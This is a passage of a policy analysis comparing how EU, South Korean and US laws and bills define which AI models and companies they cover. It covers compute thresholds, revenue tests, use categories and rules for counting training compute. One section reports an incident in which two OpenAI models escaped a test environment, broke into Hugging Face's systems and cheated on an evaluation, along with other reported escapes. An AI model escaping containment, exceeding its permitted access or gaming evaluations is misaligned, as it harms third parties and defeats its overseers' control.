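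The EU responds to this partly through the 2026 regulation, which began as a Commission proposal. The stronger duty to cooperate in Article 25 should help companies like the software firm, and the Commission must publish guidelines on how the article works. These changes help the teacher much less, because the makers of popular chatbots have strong reasons to rule out high-risk uses in their terms and a school has no bargaining power to change those terms.

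Overlap between the two tracks is a smaller problem. Checking whether a model could help someone attack a power grid has little in common with checking whether a tool ranks women below men. A company that makes both the model and the tool will do some documentation and incident reporting twice. To make this easier, the regulation gives the company a single supervisor, and the European Union argues that this makes enforcement more coherent.

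The Act overlaps more with older product-safety law, since the maker of an AI medical device has to satisfy both. According to the regulation's preamble, the Act complements those laws "without duplicating them". Even so, the regulation requires the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, requirements that can be limited because product law already gives equal protection. It also exempts machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements and leaves the details to machinery law.

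### South Korea's large models and high-impact uses

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the enforcement decree that fills in its details both took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 of the Act covers the safety of AI systems, and Articles 33 to 35 cover "high-impact" AI (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Officials called the safety duties for frontier models a world first (Jie, 2026). The EU's safety duties for such models had applied since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

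South Korea's high-impact category resembles the EU's Annex III. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear safety, transport, recruitment and loan assessments among the areas the category covers. A company must determine before launch whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if unsure. If the system is high-impact, the company must tell users. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that the company must be able to explain the system's results, prepare a plan to protect users, arrange for human supervision and document what it has done. It must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

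Article 32 requires operators of "high-performance" AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's, but accounts of the law differ on whether exceeding it is enough for the article to apply. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* and Cooley mention only the compute threshold, but both describe drafts of the decree. According to DLA Piper's guide, which covers the final decree and its July 2026 amendment, the article applies only to systems that exceed the threshold, use cutting-edge technology, and pose a level of risk that could significantly affect safety and fundamental rights. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that also combined 10^26 FLOP with further risk-based criteria.

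Article 32 is therefore more likely a both-tests rule, though an unusual one. Its second test is a judgement about the level of risk, and DLA Piper does not describe it as limited to the listed high-impact uses. If the ministry judges risk by a model's abilities, a powerful general assistant could qualify without any listed use. If it looks for an actual high-impact use, that assistant would not qualify, and neither would any model that its developer keeps in the lab. In either case, the rule can leave out a large weather model that poses little danger, but a developer cannot tell from its planned compute alone whether it will owe the duties.

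The law as a whole is still tiered. The Stimson Center notes that one system could be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties would apply. The hiring tool would not be both, because its model is far below the Korean threshold. The model's developer would have no safety duties under Article 32, and the software firm would have the high-impact duties. The supermarket chain would probably have no duties under the Act. DLA Piper says the Act covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, and the chain only uses the tool to choose its own staff. In the EU, the chain will have duties from December 2027.

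IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* criticises the draft decree for setting a compute threshold that "very few models will ever meet" and for adding nothing to the list of high-impact uses. That prediction may not hold, since Grok-3 appears to have passed the threshold already and training runs keep growing. The two extra conditions could, however, keep the number of covered models low for longer.

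The criticism that the law lacks force is more convincing when it comes to penalties. DLA Piper puts the maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company for neglecting its safety duties only if the company disobeys an order to correct the problem. The instructions for complying with Article 32 were also unfinished well after the Act took effect. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a comment on the draft notice dated 24 August, the software industry association BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until work on revising the Act was complete.

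Korea uses company size only to decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative for the ministry to contact. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that a company without a Korean address must appoint one if its annual revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, its revenue from AI services exceeds 10 billion won, or at least a million people in Korea use its services each day. These thresholds do not affect whether a model is classed as high-performance.

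## How American laws and bills pair compute with company size

Company size is a minor factor in South Korea, but in the United States it is the usual second test after compute and determines how much the developer of a large model has to do. The main American laws and bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, have no use test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of such rules, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose obligations only on model developers. For example, a supermarket chain that uses one of those developers' models to rank job applicants has no obligations under either law.

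### California's two levels of duty

SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, first applies a compute test. It covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model, so a huge weather model would not count.

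Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law adds duties for a "large" frontier developer, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training its models in a small subsidiary.

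A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), its transparency reports must also give the results of its risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. About every three months, it must send the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

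The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first proposed adding a $100 million revenue threshold to the compute threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A later version raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee described both changes as ways of addressing opponents' concerns.

This differs from the $100 million test in SB 1047, which measured the cost of the training run, priced at average cloud rates according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Jack Clark's cost estimate for a run of 10^26 operations is close to $100 million, so SB 1047's two conditions measured nearly the same thing. Revenue adds information about the company's ability to pay for compliance and, roughly, how many customers it has, but little about what the model can do.

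SB 53's heavier duties therefore follow a both-tests rule, with company size replacing use. The law does not cover the hypothetical model B, which is sold to millions of people but trained with too little compute, even if its developer earns billions.

How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Large companies hold much of the relevant expertise and evidence, so lighter rules for small developers weaken a law with that aim less than they would weaken one meant to stop dangerous releases. The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one California still has to get right.

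### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's design. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, all three use a compute threshold of 10^26 and apply a revenue condition only to large developers. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours and set a maximum penalty of $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Illinois also requires large developers to have independent audits.

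Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for public comment in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 23 July, they and four co-sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In September, the bill was still waiting in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

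The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* sets out the bill's three levels and their thresholds. Each level adds to the duties of the one before. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual independent audit. A very large developer must also keep a licensed outside organisation, called an independent verification organisation, to assess its risk controls continuously.

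Anthropic's own framework (2026) would instead apply a single set of duties, and only to developers that meet both a lower compute test and a size test.

| Measure | Compute test | Size test | What the size test does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Adds duties |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue, as in California | Adds duties |
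| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue, with a further revenue test for large developers | Exempts companies below $50 million; adds duties for large ones |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both cover 36 months | Adds duties twice |
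| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Exempts everyone else |

The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later "substantial modification", which the Commerce Department would have to define. The department could also raise the compute and money thresholds by rule.

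### What the size tests include and leave out

Four hypothetical developers show how much depends on the details. The first is a startup with $30 million in annual revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The second is a well-funded laboratory with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The third earns $700 million a year from AI and trained its largest model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The fourth earns $20 billion a year, spends $10 billion a year on AI, and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

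| Developer | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | None | None | None | None |
| Laboratory without revenue | Basic duties | None | Basic duties | All duties |
| Mid-sized company | None | None | None | All duties |
| Giant | All duties | All duties | All duties | All duties |

The hardest case for a revenue test is a laboratory that has one of the most capable models in the world but no customers, because it is still doing research or prefers to keep the model for itself. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the FRONTIER Act, criticised the June draft because such a laboratory would owe nothing, and welcomed the July bill as a correction. The July bill only partly fixes the problem. The laboratory would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the bill's large level requires revenue *and*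 spending, so the laboratory would owe no safety framework or audit however much it spent. Replacing "and" with "or", as Anthropic does, would close this gap.

Spending is also a better measure than revenue for finding dangerous models, because a company has to spend money to build one but may earn revenue long afterwards or from something unrelated. Revenue is better for deciding who can afford an audit. A legislature that wants to help companies without income could still require the audit but give them more time or a subsidy.

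The sponsors justify the levels mostly by cost. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that the bill covers only a handful of companies and that tying coverage to AI investment spares smaller innovators needless federal rules. His description fits the top level, which *Congress moves at tech pace* puts at roughly five companies. But the lowest level has no size test, so a small company that trained a model above 10^26 would also have to file reports.

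The bill's emergency powers also apply regardless of company size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. This division is sensible because a company's size affects how much routine paperwork it can handle, but not how quickly somebody should stop a dangerous model.

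### Federal rules for models and state rules for uses

The Great American AI Act draft would divide the two halves of a dual trigger between the federal government and the states. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. They could still regulate what happens after a model's release, including how companies offer and use it, and apply general laws such as those on fraud or discrimination. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the pause could apply to all three state frontier laws. State rules on companion bots and commercial chatbots would survive.

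This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the moratorium also covered state limits on AI systems and automated decisions, so it would have blocked use tests as well as compute tests.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. It would preserve state rules on deployers and users, state laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own AI purchases.

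Both proposals would leave in place laws like the Illinois Human Rights Act, which since January 2026 has barred employers from using AI in recruitment, promotion or dismissal in ways that discriminate against protected groups, and has required them to give notice that they use it. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the supermarket chain hired staff in Chicago with a tool built on a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the two laws would work together as a tiered rule. The model's developer would owe federal duties because of the compute, and the chain would owe Illinois duties because of the use.

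So two governments can produce a dual trigger without either of them writing one, but the result varies by state. If the chain opened a store in a state with no law on AI in hiring, the federal half would still apply but the use half would not, leaving only general discrimination law. In the European Union, by contrast, one statute lists the uses for all 27 countries.

The EU's Act places most of the hiring duties on the software firm that built the tool, but Illinois places its duties on the employer, who probably knows the least about how the ranking works. A state could extend its duties to the firm, but the more it required of the product's design, the closer it would come to regulating development.

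The boundary is already unclear. Many state AI laws bind both developers and deployers, or require documents and risk assessments before anyone uses a system in employment or another sensitive area. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public to be fairly safe under the draft. A law requiring changes to a model's training, testing or design before release would be much less safe, and courts would probably have to decide.

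This uncertainty matters most for duties that connect the two halves. A state might want the developer of a general model to give the software firm its test results on bias, as Article 25 of the EU's Act will require for high-risk systems. Under the June draft, the developer could argue that this regulates how it develops the model. That argument is weaker under the FRONTIER Act, because the Act's limits on the states concern catastrophic risk. A state rule about bias in hiring would probably stand, so the July bill is the better basis for a divided dual trigger.

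Dividing the tests also means that states could amend their lists of uses every year, while changes to the compute test would depend on Congress or a federal department. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. The draft would override state frontier laws, yet it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A mistake in the federal part could therefore last until Congress passed another law.

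Anthropic's own framework from June is more cautious. It would have Congress displace state law only by enacting a rigorous federal regime, and only for the functions that regime covers, with any doubt resolved in the states' favour. Hashim reports that, after the criticism of the October draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said its language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

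### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

An incident in July 2026 raised the question of how well these triggers fit a harm that begins inside a developer's own test. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped from a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models acted autonomously, in order to cheat on an evaluation. A paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee adds that this was a cybersecurity evaluation, for which OpenAI had reduced or disabled the models' ordinary safety restrictions.

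A use test could not have applied, because nobody had deployed the models for hiring, medicine or any other listed purpose, and the company they harmed was not a customer. The case resembles the hypothetical model A, which its developer used only inside the lab, and is strong evidence against relying on use alone.

A compute test can cover such a case only if the models exceed the threshold, which under SB 53 means that each took more than 10^26 operations to train. A highly capable model might take less, particularly if its developer distilled it from a larger one, and SB 53 would then require no incident report. The revenue test would not change this, because it applies only to companies that already meet the compute test.

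Even above the 10^26 threshold, a break-in that hurt nobody might not count as an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Anthropic's framework similarly counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists loss of control without that condition, so the bill would probably require a report of such a break-in. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore fix only part of the gap in SB 53.

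The incident soon entered the debate in Congress. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought a committee vote in September and new language in the bill on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

In September, California Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws with the help of four outside experts, and the state published the recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites as background dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate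 shutdown in an emergency, and would cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

Baseline standards for all developers would remove the compute threshold for at least some duties. They would cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, but they would also cover a student who trains a small classifier. If the baseline included independent testing at every stage, the student would face stricter requirements than SB 53 now places on many companies with valuable products. The announcement also mentions independent oversight of "powerful AI models", so the bill could keep a compute threshold for the expensive duties and apply only simple ones, such as incident reports, to everyone.

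The review expands California's rules on AI models and leaves their use to other statutes, including those on companion chatbots, privacy and workers. In 2024 Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored where companies deployed their systems. The recent incidents came from models being tested, and where they were deployed was not the problem.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Federal law could limit that legislation. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on auditing and incident reporting, which make up much of the review. Hashim points out that Anthropic's October draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

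### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's draft bill sets a compute threshold a tenth of the one in the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the bill when it became public in October. He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

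Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules designed for the most advanced systems would also reach developers of much weaker ones. In his view, the rules would favour established laboratories, including Anthropic, because an audit or a safety report costs a small company a larger share of its income.

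Anthropic's June framework would regulate only companies that meet both a compute threshold and a financial one. A company that crossed the 10^25 compute threshold would still be exempt unless it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The startup in the example, with $30 million in revenue, would be exempt. So would an independent developer who trains a large model on borrowed computers and gives it away.

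This answers the claim about small firms as long as a bill keeps both conditions, but it does not fully answer the word "eventually". The framework would adjust the $500 million threshold for inflation, but AI revenue has been growing far faster than prices, so more companies will pass it each year. They would no longer be small in the ordinary sense, but the framework would give a company with $600 million in revenue the same duties as one with $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act's levels handle that difference better.

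Sacks is also right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. Clark estimates that a run of that size cost about 1 percent of the yearly research spending in Anthropic's size test. Almost any company that met the spending test could afford such a run, so a developer's finances would mostly determine whether it was covered. The compute test would mainly exclude companies that earn a lot from AI but build their products on other developers' models.

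A low compute threshold still has a purpose. As algorithms improve, the mid-sized company's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, might match one that took 10^26 a year or two earlier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it, but Anthropic's framework would. But the startup's model, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, could be almost as capable, and the size test that answers Sacks's objection would exempt its developer from every duty. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may eventually need less compute and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Unless that threshold also replaced the size test, a small company with a dangerous model would remain exempt.

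Critics concerned with safety object that the October draft would require too little of companies. Hashim calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. This objection is compatible with Sacks's, which is that the bill would cover too many companies. A bill could meet both objections by requiring more of the largest developers and only incident reports from the others.

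## Setting the compute line and counting towards it

Sacks and Anthropic disagree by a factor of ten about the compute threshold, mainly because they disagree about which companies the law should cover. No experiment can settle that disagreement, but a legislature can estimate how many models each threshold would cover and write counting rules precise enough that two developers with identical training runs report the same total.

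### Choosing a number

One way to set a compute threshold is to start with the models the law should cover and estimate how much compute was used to train them. The European Commission did this for the 10^23 FLOP threshold that marks a general-purpose model. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it estimated the training compute of eight models with roughly a billion parameters, the size at which the AI Act's preamble treats a model as general. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission settled on 10^23. When the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

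The higher threshold of 10^25 is meant to identify the most advanced models, and the regulator's capacity matters more there. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advise using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can thoroughly evaluate only so many. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. Stricter rules do not always come with higher thresholds, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposed international agreements that would ban training above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

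Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each threshold would cover. They first projected total global AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They assumed that 40 percent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after. They then divided that training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of the training compute. They drew random models of each size until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median forecast, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

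| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, all models so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, all models so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27, all models so far | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The early evidence fits the forecast. Kumar and Manning cite an April 2025 Epoch AI count of about 30 models above 10^25, six of them released in the previous two months, and two above 10^26. At that pace, about 55 models would have passed 10^25 by December 2025, which is above the forecast's median but within its range. Sacks's claim that leading models now take about 10^27 is also consistent with the forecast of roughly two such models by the end of 2026.

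The forecast's own back-test is weaker support because, although its ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, the forecasters had fitted the model to data that included those years. The underlying database also leaves out obscure models, which biases the medians downwards, but some of the models counted will never be sold in Europe or America. Erben and colleagues' separate projection for 10^25, at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, gave ranges that stretched from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator that hires only enough staff for the median could easily have too few.

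The forecast also shows that any fixed threshold would only briefly suit a regulator that wants to examine 10 to 20 models. Under the median forecast, a threshold of 10^26 would already cover 24 models by the end of 2026 and 81 two years later.

### A fixed line or a moving one

A relative line avoids this growth by moving with the largest training run. Suppose the largest run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the law covers new models within a factor of ten of it. The line is then 5 × 10^25. If a later run uses 3 × 10^27, the line rises to 3 × 10^26. In the median forecast, the line covers about 15 new models each year, so the regulator's workload stays roughly constant.

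The drawback is that the developer of a new model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have duties before the record run and none afterwards, although the model would be just as dangerous. Kumar and Manning therefore base the choice on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance from the frontier. If the worry is that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, absolute compute is the relevant measure, at least until defences improve. Distance from the frontier is the better guide for learning early what new models can do.

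A moving line also makes planning harder, because a developer could start a training run without knowing which side of the line it will be on when it finishes. Erben and colleagues add that leading laboratories could time or shape their disclosures to move the line. Fixing the line at the start of each quarter would help developers plan. Basing it on the trend across several large runs, instead of on one company's record, would help keep laboratories from moving it.

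A fixed line suits notification and security requirements, which developers have to plan for before training and which take little of the regulator's time. Full evaluations by the regulator are limited by the supply of expert staff, so a relative line suits them better. A law could require developers to notify the regulator of every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, then use a relative line to decide which of those models the regulator examines itself.

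### Measuring a training run in two ways

The usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, measures compute from the model's architecture. The alternative is to measure it from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 1,320 hours, or 55 days. Each chip's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and utilisation is 40 percent.

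- 1,320 hours is 4.75 million seconds, so the chips run for 7.6 × 10^10 chip-seconds in total.
- At peak speed they would perform 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP.
- At 40 percent utilisation they perform 3.0 × 10^25.

For a model with 250 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the architecture formula also gives 3.0 × 10^25.

Real estimates seldom agree this closely. Across 23 models for which developers published enough details, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the gap can reach a factor of two. Utilisation is the main source of uncertainty in the hardware method, since it typically ranges from 20 to 60 percent in language-model training. In the example, that range alone would put the total between 1.5 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25. Peak speed also depends on the number format, and chips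 handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so using the wrong peak roughly doubles or halves the estimate.

Reading the total straight from the chips can also overstate it, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission leaves the repeated calculations out of the count, which is sensible because they add nothing to the model's abilities.

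The Commission lets providers use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. DeepSeek could therefore report 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in good faith even if the true figure were 1.26 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would require both methods and take the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). This would add little work for honest developers, since they already track chip time for their budgets, but they would have to reveal parameter and token counts that many keep secret.

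### What goes into the total

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, it counts only computation that directly updates the parameters.

| Stage | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large body of text | 8.5 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | Yes |
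| Fine-tuning on selected examples | 0.1 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, with 90 percent of it discarded | 0.8 | Yes, including the discarded data |
| Training a separate model to score answers | 0.2 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 0.1 | No |

The total is 1.04 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If the rule counted only the synthetic data that the developer kept, the total would be 9.7 × 10^24 and no notice would be due.

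Reinforcement learning has become a larger part of total training compute. The model attempts problems, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Erben and colleagues estimate that training after the main run used about 20 percent of DeepSeek-R1's compute. They also show why a rule must count the attempts as well as the adjustments. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, generating a move took about 500 times as much computation as training on it. The Commission does not list such attempts separately, but its general rule should include them.

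Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by the model itself or by other models) is more contentious. Erben and colleagues would leave this compute out when a developer could reuse the data for other models, just as nobody counts the effort people put into writing books. But the AI Act's preamble expressly includes synthetic data generation, and the Commission follows it. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that trained five models on the same private synthetic data would apparently have to add all the compute used to generate it to each model's total. The Commission exempts publicly accessible data, so a developer could lower these totals by publishing the data, but competitors could then use it too.

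Compute spent on a failed experiment doesn't count towards the threshold if the experiment contributed only knowledge to the final model. This keeps the threshold from penalising research, and it spares developers the work of deciding which past experiment contributed to which model. But if a developer later uses weights from an abandoned run in its model, the compute used to train those weights counts.

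Training compute used after release also counts. The Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider that releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps training it has to track when the total crosses the threshold.

### When somebody else modifies the model

The Commission's cutoff for treating a modifier as the new provider is one third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is 10^25 FLOP. If the software firm in the hiring example fine-tuned that model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, 1 percent of the original compute, it would have no duties as a model provider. If it used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. A run of that size costs millions of dollars, so almost no small firm would reach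 the cutoff. The Commission expects few modifications to reach it for now.

If the firm does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff for an original with systemic risk changes to one third of the 10^25 threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that used 5 × 10^24 to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would be exempt if the developer had told it the original's compute, but would count as a provider if the developer had not. The customer thus bears the consequence of the developer's secrecy, so the guidelines would be fairer if developers above 10^25 had to tell customers the figure.

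The rule also leaves a gap just under the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, but the second company does not count as the provider because it used slightly less than a third of the original compute, and the first company never reached 10^25. Neither would have to notify the Commission unless the Commission departed from its one-third criterion, which it calls only indicative. Making the modifier responsible whenever its work takes the combined total over 10^25 would close the gap. To avoid covering ordinary fine-tuning, the rule could exempt modifications that use less than a small share of the original compute.

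### Closing the accounting loopholes

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to build a more capable model while keeping its official compute count low. Its American examples use the threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, which was still in force when the paper was written.

A developer can split a run to stay under the threshold, training a model to just below it and calling the rest fine-tuning. The simplest fix is to add the fine-tuning compute to the original total, as the EU does. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that this would burden the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes. Hugging Face already hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, either in a single round or cumulatively. The figure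 comes from a scaling law in which about 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation.

Fine-tuning typically takes under 1 percent of the original compute, so this rule would cost most honest developers nothing. But the exemption is also a loophole. A developer could train a model with 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, add 14 percent, and end up just over 10^26 without a reportable total. Some methods also bring large gains for 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute, as the paper acknowledges. The better division is to make the original developer count everything, because it has the records anyway, and to keep the exemption for outsiders. (The paper's own illustration, in which models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 would fall under the American threshold, does not follow from the rule. Such a model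 would need another 8.5 × 10^25 to get there.)

**Distilling or otherwise reusing a model.** When a new model (the student) learns from an existing one (the teacher), the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes, both with substantial drawbacks. The first would cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold. That would close the gap completely, but the developer of a tiny model that sorts customer complaints would have the same duties as the developer of its enormous teacher. The student's developer might also have no way of knowing how much compute a competitor used to train the teacher.

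The paper's other proposed fix would make the threshold ten times lower for distilled models, or 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The hiring model E, distilled with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be above the EU threshold but below the American one. The factor of ten is hard to defend because much of the evidence for it concerns how much smaller the student is than its teacher, not how much compute the developer saves for equal performance. In the paper's comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Using that factor would put the EU threshold at 4 × 10^24 and leave E out.

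A combination would burden honest developers less. The law could cover a student only if both its teacher exceeded the threshold and its own training passed a floor such as 10^24. It could also require only a notice and a short evaluation at first, adding further duties only if the student proved nearly as capable as the teacher. The law would then cover E but not the complaint sorter.

The teacher may also be a large model that its developer never releases. A count that covers only released models would miss it. SB 53 partly avoids this problem, because training such a model is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

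A developer can expand a trained model by adding untrained parameters and training the enlarged version, which takes less compute than training from scratch. The first step is to count the original model's compute together with the expansion's, which the Commission's rule on reused weights already requires. This adds no real burden for a developer that expands its own model.

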